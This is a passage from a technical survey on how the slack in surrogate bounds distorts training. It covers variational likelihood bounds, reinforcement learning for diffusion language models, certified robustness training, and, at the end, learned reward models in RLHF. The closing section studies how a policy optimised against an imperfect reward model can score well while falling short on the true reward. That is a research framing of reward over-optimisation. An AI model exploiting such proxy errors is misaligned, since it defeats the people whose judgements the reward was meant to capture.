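Consistency can't explain these differences, which the paper attributes mainly to gradients. An unchosen item with zero probability gets no gradient from that training example, so the model can't learn from it, whereas the softmax gives every item some gradient. Rankmax sets its threshold by the chosen item's score, so the strongest competing items still get a gradient. That could explain its lead with the first two models, though it did as badly as Entmax with LightGCN. The differences between losses on a single model reach almost a factor of two, far more than the few per cent gained by tightening the bound.

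These results don't fully isolate the effect of optimisation, because the four losses can also have different minimisers when the item vectors have only 64 dimensions. The quadratic approximation is even harder to judge, because comparing it with the softmax loss changes both the loss and the optimiser. Its quadratic form allows training by alternating least squares, which solves exactly for the user vectors and the item vectors in turn, while the softmax loss used gradient descent. With matrix factorisation, the quadratic approximation did better than the softmax loss on MovieLens-1M (0.279 against 0.266) and Amazon electronics (0.0274 against 0.0235), but did worse on Gowalla (0.0894 against 0.0953).

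## Latent-variable models: likelihood bounds that shift the fitted parameters

A latent-variable model explains data through unobserved quantities. If a microphone records the sum of two voices, for example, the recording is the data x and the separate voices are the latent variables z. The usual way to fit the model's parameters θ is to maximise the log-likelihood ln p(x|θ), the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data. Computing it requires summing p(x, z|θ) over every possible z, which is often infeasible, so training maximises a lower bound instead. The slack is now the log-likelihood minus the bound.

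### The evidence lower bound

For any distribution q(z) over the latent variables, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO) is the average of ln p(x, z|θ) − ln q(z) when z is drawn from q.

1. The joint probability factorises as p(x, z|θ) = p(x|θ)·p(z|x, θ). The second factor is the *posterior*, the distribution of the latent variables given the data.
2. Substituting this gives ELBO = ln p(x|θ) − (average of ln[q(z)/p(z|x, θ)]).
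3. The average in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

The slack is therefore exactly this divergence, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls the inference error.

If q can be any distribution, it can equal the posterior at each θ. The bound is then tight at every θ, so maximising it over both q and θ maximises the likelihood. The expectation-maximisation algorithm does this by alternating between maximising over q and maximising over θ.

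In many models the posterior is too complicated to compute, so q has to come from a simpler family. A common choice is a *factorised* or *mean-field* distribution, which treats the latent variables as independent. The slack is then the smallest divergence from the posterior within that family, and it changes with θ because the posterior does. By the slack inequality, the fitted parameters can have a lower log-likelihood than the maximum-likelihood parameters, by up to the difference in slack between the two.

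### Two correlated variables

Suppose the posterior over two latent variables is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and correlation ρ. The closest factorised distribution has the right means but gives each variable a variance of only 1 − ρ². Its divergence from the posterior is

−½ ln(1 − ρ²).

When a factorised Gaussian approximates a two-variable Gaussian posterior with correlation ρ, the smallest possible gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This gap is about 0.14 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 at ρ = 0.9, and it doesn't depend on the sign of ρ or on the variances. Training therefore favours parameters that make the posterior less correlated, even if they fit the data less well.

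In the two-voice example, suppose each voice is a standard normal variable and the microphone adds noise of variance v to their sum. A recording of 3 could come from voices of 1 and 2 or of 2 and 1, so if one voice is higher, the other is probably lower. The posterior correlation between the voices is −1/(1 + v), which is stronger when there is less noise.

Let the true noise variance be 1/9, so ρ = −0.9. With unlimited recordings, maximum likelihood recovers 1/9, but maximising the factorised bound gives v ≈ 1.71, more than fifteen times the true value. Moving from 1/9 to 1.71 lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.07 but reduces the slack by 0.76, from 0.83 to 0.07.

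### Turner and Sahani's time series

Turner, Berkes and Sahani, in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, worked out this bias for signals that change over time. Turner and Sahani (2011) published a later version as a book chapter. The model has two hidden signals and two time steps. At the second step, each signal equals λ times its earlier value plus random variation, and each observation is the sum of the two signals plus noise of variance v. In the main example, λ = 0.9, v = 0.43 and the random variation has variance 0.19.

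The posterior now has correlations between the signals and over time. A factorised q ignores both kinds, while a *structured* q keeps one. The table gives the values that follow from their formulas with unlimited data, when training fits one parameter and holds the others at their true values.

| Correlations that q keeps | Slack at the true parameters | Fitted λ | Fitted v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
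| Between the signals | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Over time | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| *True values* | | *0.90* | *0.43* |

All three approximations underestimate λ, because a larger λ strengthens the posterior correlations. Keeping the correlations between the signals makes the bound tighter than the factorised one but gives exactly the same λ, because the slack in both bounds depends on λ in the same way.

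The tightest bound gives the worst estimate of the noise. A q that ignores correlations between the signals has less slack when v is large, as with the two voices, so training overestimates v. A q that ignores correlations over time has less slack when v is small, so training underestimates it. The factorised q ignores both, and here the two effects almost cancel. Its slack is the largest of the three but barely changes near the true noise level. Turner and colleagues say that a bound used for learning should depend on the parameters as little as possible.

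The cancellation is partly luck. Across many true parameter values, the factorised approximation was best for fitting v alone over a fairly large region, but the approximation that keeps correlations over time was always best for fitting λ alone. When Turner and colleagues fitted λ and v together, the factorised approximation lost its advantage, and the biases were often very large for all the approximations. Tightness was then only a rough guide to the best approximation. Different true parameters could also lead to the same estimates, so the estimates alone were not enough to correct the bias.

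### Importance-weighted bounds

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains two neural networks at once. The generative network defines p(x, z|θ), and the inference network takes a data point x and outputs the distribution q(z|x). One way to tighten its bound without a more flexible q is to draw K samples from q and calculate a weight w_k = p(x, z_k|θ)/q(z_k|x) for each. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x|θ), and the importance-weighted bound is the expected value of

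ln[(w_1 + … + w_K)/K].

The importance-weighted bound with K samples is at most ln p(x|θ), by Jensen's inequality. It is the ordinary ELBO when K = 1 and gets tighter as K increases.

Rainforth, Kosiorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tighter Variational Bounds are Not Necessarily Better*, found that a larger K can harm the inference network. As the bound approaches the log-likelihood, it depends less and less on q, so the inference network's expected gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The random error in the gradient estimate shrinks only as 1/√K. If training averages M such estimates, each from K samples, the signal-to-noise ratios grow or shrink as follows:

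- generative network: √(MK)
- inference network: √(M/K)

With a budget of 64 samples per data point, using them all to tighten the bound (M = 1, K = 64) instead of averaging 64 ordinary ELBO estimates (M = 64, K = 1) divides the signal-to-noise ratio of the inference network's gradient estimates by about 64. The rates in K are asymptotic, but in a test on a 20-dimensional Gaussian model, the inference network's ratio followed its predicted rate from K = 1. By K = 1,000, the network's gradient estimates were about as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one.

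The expected gradient points in a better direction when K is large, towards the q that estimates the likelihood with the least variance, but in the Gaussian test the extra noise outweighed this benefit.

Rainforth and colleagues propose three compromises. MIWAE averages M bounds of K samples each. CIWAE mixes the tight bound with the ordinary ELBO, whose gradient doesn't vanish, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the inference network's gradient grows with K again. PIWAE trains the generative network on the tightest bound and the inference network on the MIWAE bound. Rainforth and colleagues compared all three with the standard method, IWAE with K = 64, on MNIST handwritten digits, using 64 samples per image.

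| Method | 64-sample bound | Estimated log-likelihood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE (K = 1) | −86.69 | −86.21 | 0.47 |
| IWAE | −86.11 | −84.52 | 1.59 |
| CIWAE, 5% ELBO | −85.91 | −84.57 | 1.34 |
| MIWAE, M = K = 8 | −85.69 | −84.97 | 0.72 |
| PIWAE, M = K = 8 | −85.74 | −84.46 | 1.28 |

IWAE trains directly on the 64-sample bound, yet all three compromises reach a higher value of it, so IWAE's weakness here must come from optimisation and not from where the bound has its maximum. (Tighter bounds sometimes train worse in certified robustness too.) But the loosest bound, the VAE's, gave the lowest log-likelihood by more than a point, so tightening the bound did help the generative network. PIWAE's small lead over IWAE in log-likelihood isn't statistically significant.

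### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model writes tokens (words or parts of words) from left to right, so the likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. A *masked diffusion* language model starts with every token hidden and reveals them in varying orders, often several at a time. The likelihood of an answer is then a sum over all the ways of revealing it, which has too many terms to compute.

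These models therefore learn from an ELBO whose latent variables are partly masked copies of the text. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that q is a fixed noising process in a diffusion model, so training doesn't adjust it to tighten the bound. The slack in the bound can change only when the model changes.

This matters in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the log-likelihood of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Diffusion models are often trained with the ELBO in place of the log-likelihood, as in *LLaDA2.1* (2026), which calls it a "principled proxy". A high ELBO guarantees that a good answer has a high likelihood, but a low ELBO doesn't guarantee that a bad answer has a low one, because the gap between the ELBO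 and the log-likelihood may have grown instead.

A two-token answer shows how badly this can go. Suppose the answer "AA" is wrong, and the model reveals the two tokens one at a time in random order. At first it gives A a probability of 0.8 at each position, whatever the other token is. AA then has probability 0.64, and the bound on its log-probability is tight at ln 0.64 = −0.45.

Suppose training lowers only the probability of A in first position when the second position already shows A, to 0.0001. The model then almost never writes AA when it reveals the second token first, but it still does so 64% of the time when it reveals the first token first. The overall probability of AA is 0.32. The ELBO averages the logarithms for the two orders, so it falls to −4.94, the logarithm of 0.007. Lowering that probability to zero would send the ELBO to minus infinity, but the model would still write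 AA, the wrong answer, 32% of the time.

### Sandwiched policy gradients

In *SPG*, Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) keep the ELBO for good answers and use an upper bound on the log-likelihood for bad ones. Multiplying an upper bound by a negative advantage gives a lower bound, so the whole objective is still a lower bound on the one they want to maximise. To compute the upper bound for each token, they raise the model's probability of that token to a power β ≥ 1, average this over different maskings, and divide the logarithm of the average by β. They then add a constant that doesn't depend on the model.

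Training drops the constant because it doesn't affect the gradient, but without it the expression can lie below the log-likelihood. Suppose a model always writes AA when it reveals the first token first and never writes AA when it reveals the second token first. AA has probability 0.5, but with β = 1 the expression gives 0.25. The constant also grows without limit as the number of denoising steps increases, so the full bound gives almost no information about how likely a bad answer is.

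The gradient better explains any benefit. The ELBO's gradient is largest for the smallest probability, so training keeps lowering the 0.0001 in the example and does little to lower the 0.8s. With β above 1, the upper bound's gradient is largest for the largest probability, the one that keeps the bad answer likely. Estimates of the upper bound are noisy, so Wang and colleagues also tried an equal mixture of the two bounds for bad answers.

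They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH500), Sudoku and Countdown, a puzzle of reaching a target number by arithmetic. With 256-token answers, the mixture beat the best earlier method by 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH500, 27.0 on Sudoku and 18.4 on Countdown. The next table reports accuracy, averaged over three answer lengths, when only the treatment of bad answers changes.

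| Bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower bound | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Replacing the lower bound with the upper one changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.7 points, and the mixture added between 1.0 and 7.6. These gains are much smaller than the headline ones on the puzzles. Much of the remaining gain on the puzzles seems to come from the masking. Wang and colleagues masked the text block by block, to match how the model generates it, instead of at random. On Countdown, this raised accuracy from 45.4% to 69.3% with the upper bound and from 62.8% to 69.9% with the mixture.

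A simpler way to get a valid bound is to add a constant to all the rewards so that none is negative. The ELBO then gives a lower bound on the whole objective. Wang and colleagues tried this with two standard algorithms and got only 25.4% and 31.6% on Countdown, compared with 67.1% for the version with the invalid bound. They suggest that lowering the likelihood of bad answers keeps the model's output varied, and the shifted rewards no longer lower it.

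### Keeping the bound tight, or avoiding it

Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *DiPOD*, object that SPG's guarantee concerns the objective and not the individual training steps. Where the ELBO is tight, the slack is at its minimum of zero, so the slack's gradient is also zero and the ELBO and log-likelihood have the same gradient. A well-trained diffusion model starts close to this condition, but reinforcement learning increases the slack, and the updates drift away from the direction that improves the expected reward.

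Their remedy is to add a term to each update that raises the ELBO on the model's own recent answers, good and bad. If the network is flexible enough, the average ELBO over those answers is highest when the model keeps its current distribution of answers and the bound has no slack. In that case, the extra term tightens the bound without changing the distribution. Jiang and colleagues report more stable training and higher rewards than earlier methods, on language tasks and on robot control.

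Other methods do not bound the likelihood of the whole answer. One can calculate the probability of each denoising step and train on those probabilities, but this is slow. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MATH500, an update took 7.5 minutes this way, compared with 0.6 minutes for SPG. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by updating only on selected steps.

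In *GDSD*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model's predictions for masked tokens to match its own earlier predictions, adjusted up or down by the advantage. They compared this method with SPG and with ESPO, which uses the ELBO and no upper bound, starting all three from LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPG | 84.2 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
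| ESPO | 82.4 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| GDSD | 85.4 | 40.6 | 83.1 | 89.4 |

Some of these figures come from the original papers and others from Tang and colleagues' own runs, so small differences mean little. But ESPO's 11-point lead over SPG on Countdown is larger than any gain SPG made there by changing the bound. Other parts of the training method can evidently matter more than the lower bound's flaw on bad answers, though that flaw is real. GDSD leads ESPO by only 1 to 3 points on this model, but by much more on a second model, Dream-7B, where a version of GDSD averages 91.4% on Sudoku against ESPO's 71.8%.

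## Certified robustness: why looser bounds can train better networks

A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Certified robustness therefore targets the *robust error*, the share of inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong prediction. Calculating it requires a maximum over all allowed changes, which nobody can compute. Usually, each pixel may change by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is typically 2/255 or 8/255, that is, two or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

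Finding the worst allowed change exactly is NP-hard, so researchers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the allowed box for a change that raises the loss. It may miss the worst change, so accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy. The *certified accuracy* is the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that no allowed change can alter a correct prediction. It can understate robust accuracy, because the verifier may fail to find a proof for inputs that are in fact safe. Adversarial training minimises the loss on attacked images, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

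### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* (IBP) takes the least computation of any such bound. It replaces every number in the network with an interval with centre c and radius r, starting with radius ε for each pixel.

- A linear layer Wx + b turns the centres into Wc + b and the radii into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
- A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on the two ends of each interval.
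- The last layer gives the smallest possible lead of the correct label over each other label, and training applies cross-entropy to these leads.

Slack arises because the intervals don't record which numbers depend on the same input. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as independent and gives a range of −2 to 2.

Suppose a network computes the correct label's lead as ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1). This equals 1 for every x between −1 and 1, so the network is robust there. The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so the interval lower bound on the lead is 1 − 2 = −1. The robust error at this input is 0, the exact worst-case logistic loss (in base 2) is 0.45, and the IBP loss is 1.89. Of the gap between the IBP loss and the robust error, 0.45 comes from replacing errors with the logistic loss and 1.44 from the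 intervals.

Linear relaxations avoid much of this by keeping each value as a linear function of the inputs. In the example, they subtract x + 1 from x + 2 and get exactly 1. They lose precision only at a ReLU whose input could have either sign, where they replace the function with straight lines above and below it. DeepZ uses two parallel lines. CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, uses one of two lower lines, depending on the input range. The hybrid method hBox uses intervals at the uncertain ReLUs, and CROWN-IBP, another hybrid, uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the output.

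### The paradox of certified training

On a fixed network, a tighter relaxation generally certifies more inputs, so one would expect it to train better networks too. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues tested this with five relaxations in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021; journal version 2022). To measure tightness, they plotted the share of inputs each relaxation certified on an ordinarily trained MNIST network as a function of ε, and calculated the area under the curve. They then trained convolutional networks with each relaxation and certified them with the same one, using ε = 0.3 for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and ε = 8/255 for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

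| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

The loosest relaxation gave the highest certified accuracy in every column. The others didn't rank strictly from loosest to tightest, since CROWN-IBP came second on SVHN and CIFAR-10. With a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, CROWN-IBP beat IBP by 41.1% to 40.4%.

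The comparison with hBox is the most informative because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network. The IBP-trained MNIST network would therefore have a certified accuracy of at least 86.8% under hBox too, but training with hBox reached only 83.7%, so it did not find the best network by hBox's own certificate.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the highest certified accuracy any weights can reach is at least as high under a strictly tighter relaxation as under a looser one. They infer that, with a perfect optimiser, tightness alone would decide the result. That holds if the optimiser maximises certified accuracy itself, but training minimises a cross-entropy loss, and tightening a surrogate can move its minimiser to a worse scorer, as the example with three scorers showed. So when a tighter relaxation trains a worse network, the theorem does not establish whether the optimiser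 failed to find the minimum or the minimum itself has worse certified accuracy.

### Discontinuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues blame the optimisation, and point to two properties of the loss.

One is continuity. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero. When w is between −1 and 1, each ReLU could be active or inactive, so hBox uses intervals and its lower bound on the difference is −(1 + w), which falls towards −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs are certain to be active, the two terms cancel, and the bound jumps to 0. Just below w = 1, the gradient points away from the jump, although a slightly larger w would make the bound exact. CROWN has similar jumps wherever it switches from one lower line to the other.

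The other property is *sensitivity*, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of δ, the amount by which the first layer's weights shift along the gradient. Under IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Under DeepZ and CROWN, they are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can be as high as 6M² in a network with three linear layers of M units each. With 100 units per layer, the degree can reach 60,000, and such functions can have many local optima.

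Only IBP is both continuous and insensitive, so we can't tell from the table above whether these two properties or other differences between the relaxations are responsible. In a more convincing experiment, Jovanović and colleagues loosened IBP by widening every interval by ω on each side before each ReLU, which keeps the loss continuous and insensitive. Certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 13.4% at ω = 5. So tightness helps when the other two properties stay fixed. They also tried variants that were tighter than the widened IBP but discontinuous. At ω = 1, the variant with the fewest jumps reached 81.8%, while the one with the most reached 57.0%.

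### How training tightens the loose bound

The tightness scores in the table come from a network that was not trained for certification. On a network trained with IBP, the interval bound can be almost exact. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain this first for networks without ReLUs. With two layers W₁ and W₂ and equal input radii ε, the exact output radii are the row sums of |W₂W₁| times ε, while IBP gives the row sums of |W₂||W₁| times ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign cancel. For x − x, the exact radius is 0 and the IBP radius is 2ε.

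The *tightness* of a network is the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It equals 1 for every input box only if, for each pair of an input and an output, all the paths through the hidden units have the same sign. Under this condition, if a two-layer linear network has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, one can choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix freely. With random initial weights and 500 hidden units, the tightness is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth.

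Training can raise tightness substantially. Mao and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the gradients, tightness doesn't fall when a small step reduces the extra loss caused by the intervals. For ReLU networks, they measure tightness for very small boxes around real images. When they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with IBP, its tightness rose with ε to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it.

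The toy network above shows how this lowers the loss. With a weight v on its second term, the lead is ReLU(x + 2) − v·ReLU(x + 1). Reducing v from 1 to 0 leaves the true worst-case lead at 1 but raises the interval lower bound from −1 to 1, so the IBP loss falls from 1.89 to 0.45 even though the network is no more robust at this input. Reducing v also increases the errors on any other inputs that the network labels correctly only because of the subtraction.

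The optimiser has reduced the slack instead of the target, much as a factorised likelihood bound inflates the fitted noise. An accurate network that relies on cancellation has a large slack, so the slack inequality allows a large regret. Mao and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this explanation. IBP-R, whose accuracies come from earlier work, uses intervals only as a weak penalty. SABR propagates intervals from a small box around an attacked image instead of the whole allowed box.

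| Method | ε | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | not given |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | not given |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

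At both values of ε, accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255 certified accuracy falls too, so IBP's nearly exact bounds bring little benefit there. At 8/255 the two methods with tightness above 0.9 certify about three points more than IBP-R, so the restriction seems worthwhile when the allowed changes are large.

Width and depth matter for the same reason. In Mao and colleagues' tests, widening a network kept improving its fit to the training data, but deepening it helped only up to seven layers.

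### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima in the loss are why tight relaxations train worse networks, smoothing the loss should help. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at given weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable as long as the original doesn't grow too fast. The effect depends on the amount of noise. In one test, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

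Their first method needs no gradients. It evaluates the loss at pairs of opposite weight changes and moves the weights in the directions that lower it. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, computed in every case with a state-of-the-art verifier.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
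| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, DeepPoly beat IBP in all four settings, but it beat ordinary IBP training only for the smaller perturbations. Part of its advantage over smoothed IBP comes from smoothing making IBP worse, because the gradient-free method explores only a small share of the possible directions. At 8/255, smoothing also made DeepPoly slightly worse.

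A faster method averages the gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights. On a network with 1.25 million parameters, it brought DeepPoly to 59.34% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, against 56.36% for MTL-IBP, one of the strongest IBP-based methods. On a network with 281,000 parameters, DeepPoly reached 53.16% without smoothing and 54.91% with it, while plain IBP reached 45.36%. In that setting, the paradox had disappeared even without smoothing, at least relative to plain IBP. One likely reason is that a separate verifier certified the networks, so they no longer had to be certifiable by the relaxation used to train them.

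The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether discontinuity, non-smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes of the paradox. DeepPoly also requires too much computation for the seven-layer networks that hold the records. The smoothing results are good evidence that optimisation is a large part of the problem for small changes, but the evidence is much weaker for large ones.

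### The best certified accuracies

The methods with the best results on ReLU networks still use IBP, but no longer train on an upper bound. They mix the IBP loss with the loss on attacked images:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × IBP loss.

The exact worst-case loss lies between the two. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls losses *expressive* if they can move continuously from one end to the other, and reports that this flexibility is crucial for performance. A small α also reduces the effect of interval slack on the mixture. If α = 0.02, a difference of 1 in interval slack between two networks changes the mixture by only 0.02, so removing cancellation lowers the loss much less. The drawback is that the mixture can fall below the exact worst-case loss, so it certifies nothing. A verifier supplies the certificate after training, by splitting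 each problem into cases.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) extends this approach with a method called AD-CERT. It replaces the attack loss with a term that trains the network to give an attacked image the same label probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean image. Unlike the attack loss, this term isn't a formal lower bound. The paper's June 2026 comparison includes MTL-IBP, the plain mixture above, and De Palma's CC-DIST, which makes the network's internal features resemble a teacher's.

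| Setting | IBP | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.26 | 98.37 | – | 98.53 | 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80 | 93.90 | – | 93.98 | 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99 | 64.41 | 64.60 | 65.08 | 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28 | 35.41 | 35.52 | 35.84 | 40.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82 | 27.73 | 27.88 | 28.19 | 18.18 |

SortNet, which leads at 8/255, isn't a ReLU network. Its architecture guarantees that no score changes by more than the largest change to a pixel, so a prediction is certified if its score exceeds every other by more than 2ε.

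Among the ReLU networks, relying less on IBP gains about nine points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about half a point at 8/255. This agrees with *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), which tuned each method across the whole trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy and found less recent progress than earlier papers had suggested, especially for large input changes. *CTBENCH* (2024) had already found that much of the newer methods' advantage disappeared once the older ones were properly tuned, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between the mixtures is little evidence that one is better.

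Certified training still lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. AD-CERT's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under a strong attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The student's clean accuracy was lower, at 79.21%, but its certified accuracy was 65.08%. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet from 0.05 towards 0.0005, clean accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

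### When the relaxation has no slack

Even with a perfect relaxation, minimising the surrogate might not minimise the robust error. Training would then minimise the exact worst-case value of a convex margin loss φ over the allowed changes, which is called a *supremum-based* surrogate. Zhong proves that this surrogate has no useful H-consistency bound for the robust error, because any such bound that holds for all distributions must allow a target regret of at least ½ even when the surrogate regret is zero. The theorem assumes that φ never increases with the margin, that the model class contains the scorer that is zero everywhere, and that for some input one scorer in the class is positive on the whole allowed box and another is negative on all of it. Linear scorers and simple neural networks meet the conditions on the model class.

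A single input with two equally likely labels is enough to show why.

1. Let a scorer's lowest value on the box be a and its highest be b. The worst case is a margin of a for the positive label and −b for the negative one, so the expected surrogate loss is ½φ(a) + ½φ(−b).
2. By convexity this is at least φ((a − b)/2). Since a ≤ b and φ never increases, that is at least φ(0).
3. The zero scorer has a loss of exactly φ(0), so it minimises the surrogate.
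4. A score of zero counts as an error for both labels here, so the zero scorer's robust error is 1. A scorer that is positive on the whole box has a robust error of ½.

This result doesn't depend on how zero scores are counted. A scorer with tiny values that change sign inside the box also has a robust error of 1, and its surrogate loss is close to φ(0). Without an adversary this couldn't happen, because either sign gives the same error at an input where both labels are equally likely.

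*A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had shown that these convex surrogates aren't calibrated, and *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) concluded that no convex margin loss can be consistent for robust error. Zhong's theorem also covers the non-convex sigmoid loss, but not the ramp loss. At the coin-flip input, a score of zero has a ramp loss of 1 for both labels, while a score of at least 1 on the whole box has an average loss of ½ over the two labels. Minimising the ramp loss therefore rules out wavering scorers.

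How much this matters depends on the data. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves that, under reasonable assumptions about the distribution, a convex surrogate is consistent exactly when the most robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* defines this uniqueness to mean that, given any two optimal classifiers, every classifier that agrees with both wherever they agree is also optimal. The coin-flip input does not meet this condition, because "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal but a classifier that switches between them inside the box is not.

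Zhong also recovers a useful bound for the hinge loss when no input has a label probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and the bias of a linear scorer can reach at least 1. The target regret is then at most 4/3 times the sum of the surrogate regret and the surrogate's minimisability gap. Most photographs in CIFAR-10 have an unambiguous label, so probabilities in that range are probably rare there. The minimisability gap is harder to dismiss, since even adversarially trained networks misclassify more than a quarter of the images under attack at 2/255.

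## Learned reward models: bounds that hold only near the reference policy

Nobody has a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer. Developers therefore fit a neural network, the *reward model*, to human judgements, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and it usually goes as follows:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers. The result is the *reference policy* π_ref. (A policy gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability.)
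2. They sample pairs of answers from the reference policy, and people pick the better answer in each pair.
3. They train the reward model R̂ to predict these choices. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))), where R is the true reward.
4. They adjust the policy π to maximise the average of R̂ minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which penalises departures from the reference policy.

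The loss in step 3 is the logistic loss, with R̂(preferred) − R̂(rejected) as the margin. With unlimited data and a free choice of function, minimising this loss gives the correct reward difference for every pair of answers that the data cover. Problems arise because step 4 can make answers common that the data hardly cover.

Since the target is a reward to maximise, a useful surrogate would be a lower bound on it, but the learned reward R̂ is not one. Its error can have either sign, and preferences don't determine its level, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. If the error never exceeded c in size, R̂ − c would be a lower bound, and the policy that maximises R̂ would fall at most 2c short of the best true reward. But nobody knows such a c. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) find that in many realistic cases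 the true reward and its proxy differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### Error–regret mismatch

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study how a reward model can have a low error and still produce a bad policy. They measure the average size of the error over the data distribution D, as a fraction of the true reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. For an error limit ε and a regret limit L, they call a data distribution *safe* if optimising any reward model with an average error of at most ε gives a regret below L.

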